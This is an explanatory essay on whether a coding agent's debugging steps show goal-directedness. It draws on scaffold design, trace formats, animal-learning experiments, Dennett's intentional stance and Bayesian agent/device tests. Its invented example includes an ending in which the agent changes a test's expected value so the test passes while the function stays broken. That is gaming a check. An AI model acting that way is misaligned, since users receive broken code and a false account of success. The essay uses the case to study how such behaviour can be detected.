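# Whether an AI agent's debugging steps show that it is goal-directed

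## What a debugging trace contains and what is being asked of it

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to work on software. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and checks the results, often for many steps without a person's help. Much of this work is debugging, which means finding the cause of a fault and repairing it. When debugging, an agent often adds lines that print a program's values, tries a change, sees that it did not help and undoes it. A human programmer who did these things would be pursuing a goal, and it is natural to describe the agent the same way. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about when that description is justified.

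A system is goal-directed to the degree that it selects its actions because they lead to a certain outcome. This is difficult to establish, since an agent can add a print statement that helps find a bug without having chosen it for that reason.

### The loop, the scaffold and the trace

A language model by itself only produces text. To make it act, developers wrap it in a program that carries out its requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. The program first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools (one of which runs shell commands), the current folder and the user's request. The model returns either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command and return the output". After a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the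 call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message with no tool call.

Each request in Codex is self-contained, so at the twentieth step the model can use only what the first nineteen left in the prompt, including an encrypted copy of its earlier reasoning. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter one, so a late step may be based on a condensed version of the early ones.

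Bolin calls the software around the model a harness, and Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, call it the agent program. The following sections call it the scaffold, as many others do. The scaffold supplies the model's tools, instructions and memory, and "agent" means the model and the scaffold together. Anthropic likewise says, in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, that evaluating an agent means evaluating both together.

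A step that looks like the model's choice may be part of the scaffold's routine, which matters for anyone trying to infer goals from behaviour. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 scaffolds, which range from one that gives the model no tools to call to one with 37 kinds of action. Some take the model through a fixed series of stages, while others search over many candidate repairs. In a scaffold that searches, the search algorithm may return to an earlier version of the code without any decision by the model.

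A scaffold can script much of an agent's debugging. *Debug Mode* describes a setting in Cursor, a commercial code editor, in which the agent proposes several possible causes of a bug, adds log statements, asks the user to reproduce the bug, reads the logs, makes a small repair and then removes the log statements. An observer who sees an agent take these steps in Debug Mode learns little about what the model would do unprompted.

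The scaffold can save everything that passes through it. The saved record of one run is the trace, also called a trajectory or transcript. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, define it as a sequence of triples, each containing a thought expressed by the model, an action such as running a compiler, and the result of that action. Actual trace files hold somewhat more. In Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, a file standard for several coding agents, an agent's step can include a timestamp, a message, the model's reasoning, each tool call with its exact arguments, the resulting output, and the amount of text the model processed.

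Even a full trace may show only a paraphrase of the agent's reasoning. Codex passes along a readable summary with the encrypted original, and Anthropic states in its developer documentation that the visible text is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". A trace can also mislead about what the agent achieved. In *Demystifying evals*, Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends by announcing that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

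### One bug with two endings

A small invented case will serve for the rest of the discussion. A user writes: "The test for `total` is failing. Please fix it." The function is this:

```python
def total(values):
    """Return the sum of all the numbers in the list."""
    items = list(set(values))
    result = 0
    for i in range(len(items)):
        result += items[i]
    return result
```

The test calls `total([2, 5, 5])` and expects 12. The trace runs as follows.

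1. The agent runs the test, which fails: the function has returned 7.
2. It opens the file and reads the function.
3. It adds a print statement inside the loop and runs the test again. Two lines appear, although the list has three numbers.
4. It writes that the loop probably stops one item too soon, which programmers call an off-by-one error, and changes `range(len(items))` to `range(len(items) + 1)`.
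5. It runs the test, which still fails, now because the loop asks for an item that does not exist.
6. It puts the original line back.
7. It writes a second guess, that the list is already too short when the loop begins. A one-line script applies `list(set(...))` to the test's input and prints `[2, 5]`. The `set` operation discards repeated values, and so it has dropped one of the fives.
8. It changes the faulty line to `items = values`, deletes the print statement and runs the test, which passes.

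Suppose the first seven steps stay the same and only the eighth differs. The agent opens the test file, changes the expected value from 12 to 7, deletes the print statement and runs the test, which passes. The function still discards repeated numbers, so it still returns 7 for a list that adds up to 12.

A debugging step is any action the agent takes to find or repair the fault before it submits its answer. In this trace, step 3 is instrumentation, where the agent adds something to the program to expose its internal state. Step 6 is backtracking, where the agent abandons a line of work after finding evidence against it. The script in step 7 is a diagnostic run because its only use is to supply information.

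Steps 4 to 7 have the form of hypothesis testing. Zeller's *Scientific Debugging*, a textbook chapter for human programmers, describes the method. The programmer observes a failure, forms a hypothesis about its cause, derives a prediction, tests the prediction by experiment, and then refines or replaces the hypothesis. Zeller's example is a sorting program that receives 11 and 14 but prints 0 and 11. One hypothesis is that the list is correct until the sorting routine begins. Inspecting the list just before the routine shows that it already contains a stray third element, which refutes the hypothesis. The cause is a length that is one too large, the same kind of error that the agent wrongly suspects in step 4.

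Zeller recommends a logbook with columns for hypothesis, prediction, experiment, observation and conclusion. A trace resembles such a logbook, but some of its columns are unreliable. It records the experiment and the observation as a command and its output. It includes a hypothesis only if the model writes one down, and the reader often has to guess the prediction. In step 4 the agent never writes "if I am right, the test will now return 12", so the edit could be an experiment, an attempted repair or both.

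Ordinary descriptions of a trace also go beyond the evidence. Saying that the agent "suspects" an off-by-one error credits it with something like a belief, but the trace contains only a sentence about the loop, followed by an edit that fits the sentence.

### Which goal, and whose?

The two endings suggest two candidate goals, meaning specific outcomes an observer might think the agent is pursuing: "make the function correct" and "make the test pass". Steps 1 to 7 serve either goal, since knowing why the function returns 7 helps an agent that means to repair it and can help an agent that only needs the test to pass. The repair in the original step 8 also serves both goals, but changing 12 to 7 serves only the second.

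The second ending is an example of reward hacking, or satisfying a test or score by a shortcut that defeats its purpose. In *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic warns that its Claude models can focus too much on passing tests at the expense of general solutions. It suggests telling the model, "Tests are there to verify correctness, not to define the solution," and asking it to report an incorrect test to the user rather than work around it.

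Someone who asks whether the agent was "really trying to fix the bug" is asking whether it is goal-directed at all, which goal it has, and whether that goal is the user's. These are separate questions, because an agent could be goal-directed but have a different goal from the user's.

Language models learn from text that includes many accounts of programmers adding a print statement after a test fails, so a model might produce step 3 because such a step usually comes next. The agent could still be goal-directed elsewhere in the run, because goal-directedness comes in degrees. For example, it could add print statements by rote but choose its diagnostic runs for what they will reveal.

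Even if the agent is clearly pursuing a goal, it is hard to tell which one. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrate the problem with a mouse that goes through a maze to a piece of cheese. Its goal might be this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and its path would look the same in each case. Likewise, the debugging agent's goal might be to make `total` correct for all lists or to make this one test pass, but it could also be to pass every test in the project or to reach a state in which the user stops asking.

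Whether the goal is the user's depends on facts about the user. The request mentions only the test, but the description inside the function, "the sum of all the numbers in the list", shows that 12 is right. The second ending is therefore a divergence from user intent, which is a departure from what the user asked for or meant. If the description had been "the sum of the distinct numbers", the test would have been wrong, and changing 12 to 7 might have been what the user needed, preferably with an explanation.

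A good result does not settle the matter either. An agent whose goal is to make the test pass will repair the function whenever that is the easiest way to pass. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that a system with the wrong goals can behave well when doing so is useful to it. They add that failure is ambiguous too, because an agent may pursue the right goal but lack the ability to reach it. An agent that gave up after step 6 might have been as intent on correcting the function as one that repaired it.

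The answers matter first for explanation, because an observer who has correctly identified an agent's goal knows what to expect from it in new cases. If this agent aims to write correct functions, it should report a faulty test when it finds one, whereas if it aims to pass tests, its work should be worst where the tests check the least.

They matter for trust because users seldom see the steps. Hutter and Pradel point out that agents typically work on a local copy of the code and that the user receives only the final submission. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that many agent failures are visible only in the trace, and they want deployment decisions to rest on it, so it is important to know what conclusions a trace can support. A reviewer who sees patient, orderly work in steps 1 to 7 may become less careful just before the decisive step.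 Careful diagnosis is some evidence of competence, but in this example it is no evidence about which ending will follow.

How to correct the behavior also depends on the answers. If the scaffold prescribes a bad routine, its developers can rewrite the routine. If the agent edited the test because it misread the function's description, a clearer description may be enough. An agent that aims at passing tests needs something else, such as different training or a test file it cannot edit. Greater skill alone might only make its shortcuts harder to spot.

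### Three criteria for having a goal

Arghal and colleagues note that there is no established method for attributing goals to agents. Rajcic and Søgaard divide current approaches into behavioural ones, based on what a system does, and mechanistic ones, based on its internal workings. The behavioural group contains two ideas that require different evidence, so there are three criteria to compare.

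The behavioural criterion, in the narrower sense used in the next section, concerns how an agent's actions vary with obstacles, information and the value of the outcome. An agent that kept adding print statements after the user had told it the exact cause of the bug would do badly on this criterion.

The intentional stance, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. By this criterion, the debugging agent has the goal of producing a correct function if assuming that goal predicts its steps better than rival assumptions do.

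The mechanistic criterion requires the model to have internal states that represent the goal and help cause the agent's actions. Researchers look for such states by examining the model's activations (the numbers its network computes as it processes text) and by altering them to see how the agent's behavior changes.

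## Behavioural tests for goals, applied to debugging steps

The behavioural criterion began with an attempt to make "purpose" a respectable scientific word. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study animals and machines in the same way, by their inputs and outputs rather than their inner construction. They call active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation to some other object. They admit that this definition is vague and rely on examples. A clock serves its owner's purpose and moves in an orderly way, but it does not move towards a final condition. A person can use a gun for a purpose or fire it at random, whereas a torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in itself.

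Unlike the gun, the torpedo uses negative feedback, meaning that the remaining error between its course and the target controls what it does next. A frog's strike at a fly is too quick for any signal from the fly to correct it. Rosenblueth and his co-authors list such cases as a kind of purposeful behaviour, yet also suggest that all purposeful behaviour needs negative feedback.

The scaffold returns the output of each command to a coding agent, but the agent's next step may not depend on that output. In the trace of the `total` function, the print statement in step 3 showed two lines for a list of three numbers, and the agent then edited the range of the loop. To test whether the output led to this edit, an experimenter can rerun the session up to step 3 and alter the output to show all three numbers, which removes the reason to think that the loop stops too soon. If the agent now edits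 the addition instead, the output affected its choice; if it still edits the range, the output did not. A model's choices vary from run to run, so the experimenter has to run each version many times and compare how often each edit follows.

An agent's edits need to reduce the error over time as well as depend on the output, because a system can respond to every signal and still get no nearer to its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, corrects too strongly the other way and swings more and more widely until it misses. An agent that lengthens the loop by one, then shortens it by two, then lengthens it by three is overcorrecting in a similar way.

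They also distinguish between behaviour that only follows a signal and behaviour that predicts. An amoeba moves towards whatever it is reacting to, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse will be. An agent that edits whichever line the latest error message mentions resembles the amoeba. An agent that looks up which other functions call `total` before changing it behaves more like the cat.

### Reaching the same end by another route

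Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel later described goal-directed systems by two properties, plasticity and persistence. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives Nagel's definitions. A system's behaviour is plastic with respect to a state if the system can reach it by alternative paths or from different starting positions. The behaviour is persistent if, within limits, the system can adjust to events that could keep it from that state. The usual example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it at rates that change with the concentration.

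McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, describes the same two properties in terms of a path. Persistence is returning to the path after an error, and plasticity is finding it from different starting points. McShea's examples of goal-directed things include thermostats, developing embryos, people and the evolutionary process itself, and McShea argues that each of them moves within a larger structure that directs it. A homing torpedo, for instance, moves within the sound that spreads from the target ship. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), which develops this theory, adds that goal-directedness requires no intentionality, so nothing in the system has to be about the goal in the way that a desire is.

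For a coding agent, the larger structure includes the scaffold and the project's tests. If the scaffold reruns the tests after every edit and keeps the agent running until they pass, much of the persistence in the trace comes from the scaffold. To study the model itself, an observer has to switch that routine off.

"Persistence" in this sense means finding another way to get the information a failed step was meant to provide, rather than repeating the step. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, warn that a language model can fall into a loop of repeated outputs, so counting repetitions cannot distinguish habit from deliberate effort. Suppose the test runner discards all printed text, so the print statement in step 3 shows nothing. The agent could still get the values by writing them to a file, raising an error that contains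 them, or calling the function by hand, but not by adding four more print statements.

To test plasticity, the experimenter varies the starting point. The same fault might first appear as a wrong figure in an invoice, several functions away from `total`, or a colleague might have left a misleading partial repair in the file. An agent working towards a correct function should find the same faulty line from either starting point. After step 8, the experimenter can introduce a harsher disturbance by quietly restoring the line that discards repeated numbers. If the agent reruns the test and sees it fail, it should repair the function again.

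How an agent responds to an obstacle can also reveal its goal. If the function's file is locked, the agent might report this to the user, or it might change the expected value in the test from 12 to 7. Both responses show persistence after a disturbance, but the first fits the goal of a correct function and the second fits the goal of a passing test.

Giving up is harder to interpret. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that not all purposeful human behaviour is persistent and plastic, because people swap goals or drop them, sometimes at the first setback. An agent that stops when its tool fails may have had no goal, or a goal that was not worth the extra effort.

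### Goals and habits

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants food and pressing brings it, or because the lever simply triggers the press. The behaviour looks the same either way, and psychologists of animal learning have devised experiments to tell the two explanations apart.

In an experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then used injections of lithium chloride to make some of the rats ill after eating pellets, until these rats ate fewer of them. When given the lever again, those rats pressed it less than rats whose illness had not coincided with the pellets. No pellets arrived during this test, so the rats could not learn from it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to be pressing less because of what they already knew about the lever and the pellets. Psychologists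 call this procedure outcome devaluation.

After long training the effect can vanish, and a rat will go on pressing for food it no longer wants. This behaviour is usually called a habit. But Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) note in *Hierarchical Action Control* that even heavily trained animals soon stop if the devalued food actually arrives. Dickinson traces habits to training in which the animal no longer experiences any link between how much it presses and how much food it gets. The same activity can therefore be a goal-directed action in one animal and a habit in another.

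A companion experiment does not change the food's value but breaks its link to the lever. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes how the experimenter starts giving the same reward whether or not the animal presses the lever, and the animal presses less. Balleine and Dezfouli define an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive to changes in both the value of the outcome and the causal link between the action and the outcome.

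Both procedures can be closely adapted to debugging. To devalue the outcome, an experimenter can have the user write after step 3 that the whole module, tests included, will be deleted this afternoon. An agent that was collecting evidence in order to repair `total` then has no reason to collect more. The message must not mention print statements or tell the agent to stop, because otherwise an agent that stopped might only be following an instruction. To break the link between action and outcome, the experimenter can change the project so that every test run already displays the value of every variable. The information is as useful as before, but a print statement no longer adds to it. An agent that prints values for what they reveal should leave out the print statement, while one that prints by rote will still include it.

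The animal experiments also show that such a test can easily mislead. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever or the reverse, and eventually rewarded them with sucrose. Half of the rats received the lithium injection straight after the sucrose session, and the others received it six hours later, too late to put them off sucrose. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats that had been put off it performed the last action less often than the others, but performed the earlier action just as often. In a second experiment, the earlier action declined only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again after the injection.

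Most debugging steps come early in a chain like this one. A single print statement after the user's message is therefore weak evidence of rote behaviour, and whether the agent stops within the next several steps is better evidence. The analogy should not be taken further than that, because nothing in a language model obviously corresponds to tasting the sucrose again.

Balleine and Dezfouli raise a more general difficulty, which is that an animal or person may fail these tests for reasons other than habit. They may be confused or forgetful, or unable to combine a belief about the outcome with a desire for it. A coding agent can forget the user's message about the deleted module if the scaffold drops it when condensing a long prompt.

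It is also possible that the outcome never lost its value. In some earlier studies, people ate one snack until they were tired of it, and researchers then counted the key presses that earned more of it. Many participants kept pressing, and some researchers concluded that they had formed habits after a single day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with money, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss, and analysed the results of 107 students. Most adjusted their behaviour, and three days of training produced no more habitual behaviour than one day did. Habit-like pressing was more common among students who had misunderstood the instructions.

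An agent may likewise still have a reason to continue after a user says that a bug no longer matters, such as a standing instruction in the scaffold to leave every test passing. Experimenters can check whether devaluation has worked on a rat by offering it free pellets and seeing whether it still eats them. Similarly, they can offer the agent a finished repair and see whether the agent still applies it. If it does, the repair has kept its value, and further print statements don't show whether the agent is acting out of habit.

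Habits can also be part of goal-directed behaviour. On Balleine and Dezfouli's account, practice binds several movements into a single unit, which a goal-directed process selects as a whole. "Add a print statement, run the test, delete the print statement" could well be such a unit for a coding agent. Deleting the line may be automatic even when the decision to start the sequence was not, so that decision is the better thing to test.

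### When a check is worth its cost

Adding a print statement does not bring `total` closer to returning 12. A test that counted only progress towards the repair would score the step as wasted, along with the diagnostic run in step 7. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, found similar moves in Tetris, a video game in which players turn and shift falling pieces to fit them together. Some of these moves are best understood as ways of making the problem easier to think about. Kirsh and Maglio call them epistemic actions and contrast them with pragmatic actions, which bring the player closer to the goal. A player can rotate a piece on the screen faster and more reliably than in the head. Similarly, an agent could work out from the code what `items` contains, but running the program is easier and less prone to error.

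An agent that undoes a step may still be pursuing a goal. In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh found that people learning Tetris reversed a larger share of their moves as they improved, even though they also became faster. Reversals therefore can't simply be counted as mistakes, though the finding doesn't show that all backtracking is skilful, since a bad edit to a large program can do much more harm than a reversed move in Tetris.

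Nothing visible marks an action as epistemic. Neth and Payne (2002), who looked for such actions in people solving a puzzle, observe in *Thinking by doing* that only the motive and the effects on thinking set them apart. Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, doubts that epistemic and pragmatic actions are separate categories, because they overlap so much. Step 4 of the trace, for example, could be a repair or an experiment.

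Decision theory can help avoid this problem because it provides a way to judge when gathering information is worthwhile without considering motives. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes the value of information as the benefit of resolving an uncertainty before making a choice. For someone who cares only about average outcomes, this value is the expected gain.

Suppose a program prints a wrong figure, and the fault lies either in the code that reads the input or in the code that formats the output. The first suspect stands at 60 per cent and the other at 40. Repairing the wrong one wastes 10 minutes, and a conclusive check takes 1 minute. An agent that goes straight for the likelier suspect will be wrong 40 per cent of the time and will waste 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes on average. With the check it spends 1 minute and wastes none, so checking saves 3 minutes. At 95 and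 5 per cent, going straight ahead wastes only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 minutes on average, and the same check loses half a minute. In general:

saving = (chance that the likelier suspect is not to blame × cost of a wrong repair) − cost of the check

With these figures, an agent that wants the bug fixed quickly should check when its doubt is above 10 per cent and skip the check when it is below.

Real checks are seldom conclusive. Suppose this one points to the right suspect only 80 per cent of the time, whichever suspect that is. If the suspects' chances of being the cause are 60 and 40 per cent, the agent should still follow the result. It will be wrong 20 per cent of the time, which wastes 2 minutes on average. Adding 1 minute for the check, it still saves 1 minute compared with not checking. If the chances are 95 and 5 per cent, a result pointing to the unlikely suspect raises that suspect's chance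 to only about 17 per cent. The agent should repair the likely suspect whatever the result, so the minute spent on the check is wasted.

| Situation | Average cost without the check (minutes) | Average cost with the check (minutes) | Saved by checking (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40, conclusive check | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 95/5, conclusive check | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 60/40, check right 80% of the time | 4 | 3 | 1 |
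| 95/5, check right 80% of the time | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 60/40, bug no longer matters | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The last row is another form of outcome devaluation. Once nobody needs the repair, a wrong one does no harm, so no check is worth the effort. The same reasoning applies to breaking the link between action and outcome. If the test run already displays every variable, a print statement cannot change any decision, so it has no benefit to offset the effort of adding it. The reasoning also covers the earlier test with altered output, because information that could never affect the next edit was not worth collecting.

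An experimenter could give the agent a log of 100 past failures, with the input code responsible for either 60 or 95 of them, and keep everything else the same. A single trial would prove little, because an agent that does a diagnostic run even when the log shows 95 may place little value on the time it takes, or may distrust the log. The useful evidence is the difference in how often the agent checks under the two conditions. If it checks equally often in both, it is probably following a routine or ignoring the log. If it checks much more often when the log shows 60, it is choosing its diagnostic runs at least partly for the information they provide.

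### Marbles, dried-up streams and spiders

The best-known objection to the behavioural criterion is that it counts too many things as goal-directed. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from any point on the side, which is plasticity, and rolls back after a push, which is persistence, but nobody thinks it has a goal. Nagel saw this problem and also required that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent of one another. Bedau considers several readings of this requirement and finds a counterexample to each.

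If a goal-directed system must have two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity and the temperature of the band both affect its swing. If it must have two independent forces that bring it back, a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes the kidneys and muscles that regulate water in the blood, which were supposed to be a clear case of goal-directedness. Nagel's last version requires the system's own structure to create the balance between disturbance and correction. A steam engine's governor meets this condition because it has no effect on the engine's speed once someone disconnects it, but a marble in a bowl also stops returning to the centre once someone smashes the bowl. Requiring complexity does not help either, because a pendulum whose length varies with the number of vehicles on the Golden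 Gate Bridge, an example from Bedau, is complex but not goal-directed.

Bedau concludes that behaviour must also have value to count as goal-directed. A woodpecker's hunt for grubs benefits the woodpecker, whereas the marble's return to the bottom benefits nobody. This may be right about woodpeckers, but it would exclude a coding agent that works ingeniously to make a test pass and helps nobody by doing so, even though users would especially want to know about such an agent.

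Okasha, discussing Nagel, distinguishes what makes a process goal-directed from how an observer can tell that it is, and this distinction supports a better reply. Bedau's pendulums are a serious problem for defining goal-directedness as persistence and plasticity, but less of a problem for using behaviour as evidence of it. The stricter tests also give better evidence than the loose ones. The marble rolls down whether or not anything depends on it, and it never delays to find something out.

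An ordinary thermostat is a slightly harder case because it does work by feedback. McShea accepts that it is goal-directed, and we can agree if goal-directedness comes in degrees. But a thermostat will heat an empty house all winter, and it never takes an extra reading to decide between two equally likely explanations of the cold. An agent that passes only the feedback test has given no more evidence of goal-directedness than a thermostat does.

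Impossible goals raise the opposite worry, that the criterion excludes too much. A salmon swims towards the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up. No signal can come from a stream that no longer exists, so feedback from the goal cannot be what makes the salmon's behaviour goal-directed. A coding agent also has an impossible goal when a user asks it to satisfy two tests that contradict each other, or to find a bug in a function that has none. One can answer that the salmon would enter the stream if it existed, but Okasha is not persuaded by appeals to hypothetical behaviour and would rather look directly at internal factors. That preference is reasonable in biology, where nobody can repeat a salmon's journey under the same conditions. In software, the hypothetical cases can be tested directly. An experimenter can save the session at step 3, remove the contradictory test and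 run the agent again from the same point, as many times as necessary.

Learned routines are the most troublesome alternative explanation for coding agents' behaviour. Portia spiders, which hunt other spiders, take long detours around obstacles and lose sight of their prey on the way. Okasha reports experiments in which the spiders picked their direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, although they seem to scan the ground and plan a route first. Language models learn from accounts of debugging that include what people did when a tool failed. "If printing shows nothing, write to a file" may be a rule of thumb like the spider's, and an agent that follows it will pass the blocked-tool test.

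Experimenters exposed the spider's rule by putting it in situations where the rule and a real plan would lead to different behaviour, and the same approach works here. The blocked tool should be one that few programmers have written about. The odds, the seriousness of a mistake and the usefulness of the check should vary independently, so that no single cue in the prompt gives away the right response. If the agent still checks when checking is worthwhile and stops when it is not, its behaviour is hard to explain by a short list of rules. A long enough list could imitate any behaviour, so the remaining dispute is about what goes on inside the model. Okasha expects that the link between behaviour and inner representation is too loose for fully explicit criteria, and that some judgement will always be necessary. Even so, an agent's responses to a hundred well-chosen variations are a much safer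 basis for that judgement than one tidy trace.

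## Predicting an agent by the goals ascribed to it

An observer needs a reason to describe an agent by a goal rather than by a long list of rules. Dennett's reason was practical, since the observer may be able to predict as much from the goal as from the list, with far less work.

### Three stances

Dennett described three stances, or strategies for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. For a coding agent, this would mean following the electrical state of the chips that run the model, which nobody could do in practice. The design stance assumes that the system works as designed. Someone who knows that a scaffold reruns the tests after every edit can predict the test run in step 5 of the `total` trace without ascribing a goal to the model.

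An observer who takes the intentional stance works out what the system ought to believe, given what it has encountered, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do what best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. By step 6, the debugging agent has seen the loop run only twice for a list of three numbers, and then seen a longer loop run out of items. If the agent wants `total` to be correct, it should now examine the list before the loop begins, and it does so in step 7.

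Each of the higher stances saves effort by leaving out detail that sometimes matters. If the scaffold shortens the prompt and drops the user's request, the agent may do things that no sensible set of beliefs and desires would predict. The observer then has to go back to the design stance to explain them.

Some critics took Dennett to mean that goals are only convenient fictions. He replied in "Real Patterns" (1991) with the example of a picture made of black and white dots. One can transmit the picture by listing every dot, but if it shows stripes with a few stray dots, it takes less space to describe the stripes and list the exceptions. Dennett counts the stripes as a real pattern because this shorter description is available, whether or not anyone has noticed it. He thinks goals and beliefs are patterns of this kind in behaviour. "It is trying to find out where the missing five went" describes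 most of steps 3 to 7, and would have let a reader guess step 7 in advance. Dennett accepted that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right.

Philosophers call the general view interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They apply it to language models because a model can apparently use a new name to refer to a new thing, which is puzzling if models only pass on what people have written. They emphasise that very simple creatures could have such attitudes, and that having them need not involve consciousness, sentience or intelligence. On this view, a debugging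 agent could want the function to be correct even if no particular state inside the model stands for that want.

Dennett defines an intentional system as anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. Many people would object that whether an agent was trying to fix a function can't depend on how useful somebody finds that description. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, accepts this objection but keeps Dennett's method, treating predictive success as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent. If nobody can explain a system's behaviour well without ascribing goals to it, that is evidence that it really has them, just as the fact that gravity explains so much about physical systems is evidence that gravity exists. List adds that a correct low-level description doesn't rule out a correct high-level one, since people who vote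 are also networks of firing neurons.

The two positions differ on a machine that stores a ready-made answer for every possible situation. If its answers matched those of a keen debugger, it would seem to have a keen debugger's goals under Dennett's definition, whereas List could say that the evidence was misleading. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss such a machine in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* and note that nobody could build one. Storing the outputs of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for every possible input would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. For agents that exist, both positions require an observer to find out whether a goal explains the behaviour better than the best explanation without one.

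### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device when they describe it by its response to each input, and an agent when they describe it by what it is trying to achieve. Any system can be described either way, so they ask which description makes the observed actions more probable.

Three examples from Dennett illustrate the idea. Physics describes a falling stone better than a goal does, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third is a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical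 description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. Similarly, a coding agent that reacts to each output without planning could be easier to describe by a goal.

Orseau and colleagues give the two descriptions equal probability at the start. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

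probability of an agent = P(actions if an agent) ÷ [P(actions if an agent) + P(actions if a device)]

Some invented figures show how this works for debugging steps. Suppose that a system with the goal of writing a correct function would undo a failed edit 80 per cent of the time, and one with a trained habit of undoing failed edits would do so 60 per cent of the time. Seeing one revert raises the probability that the system has the goal from 0.5 to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 0.57. Now suppose instead that the test run already displays every variable and the system skips its usual print statement. If a system with the goal would skip it 70 per cent of the time and one acting from habit 10 per cent, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1), or 0.88.

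| Observation (illustrative figures) | Chance if it has the goal | Chance if it has the habit | Probability of the goal, starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoes a failed edit | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Skips a check whose answer is known | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Skips it, but the habit often includes skipping | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.26 |

It would take seven independent reverts to shift the odds as far as one skipped check, but reverts in a single trace are not independent. A system that has undone six failed edits in a row may have a strong habit of reverting, which makes the seventh revert likely with or without a goal.

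The last row of the table shows the weak point of the calculation. If programmers in the training data often left out uninformative print statements, a trained habit would leave them out too, and the skipped check is hardly better evidence than the revert. The calculation depends most on how likely a trained habit is to skip the check, and an observer who does not know what the model learned from can only guess at that figure.

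Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their method, a device chooses each move from what is directly in front of it and the direction of its last move, which allows about 100 trillion sets of fixed rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, 36 steps away, the calculation still favoured an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach by any simple rule. The method classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device.

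A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps was also classified as a device, with probability 0.92, although neither the device description nor the agent description predicted its moves well. A low probability of agency therefore does not mean that anyone has found the rule behind the behaviour.

In another run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The path looked more like the work of a device when the model allowed an agent only one goal. Once the model allowed occasional changes of goal, an agent was by far the better explanation. Assuming a single goal could also mislead someone reading the `total` trace with the second ending. The agent may have wanted only a passing test from the start, or it may have been trying to repair the function until step 8.

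### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how strongly a system's behaviour points to a particular goal. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where entropy is a measure of randomness.

The observer first lists the actions available at each decision and assigns a value to each outcome according to the candidate goal. For every level of success that is possible, the observer then constructs a predictor that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as it can be, so that it assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. MEG is the amount by which the best of these predictors beats random guessing:

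MEG = max over p of E[ Σ ( ln p(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

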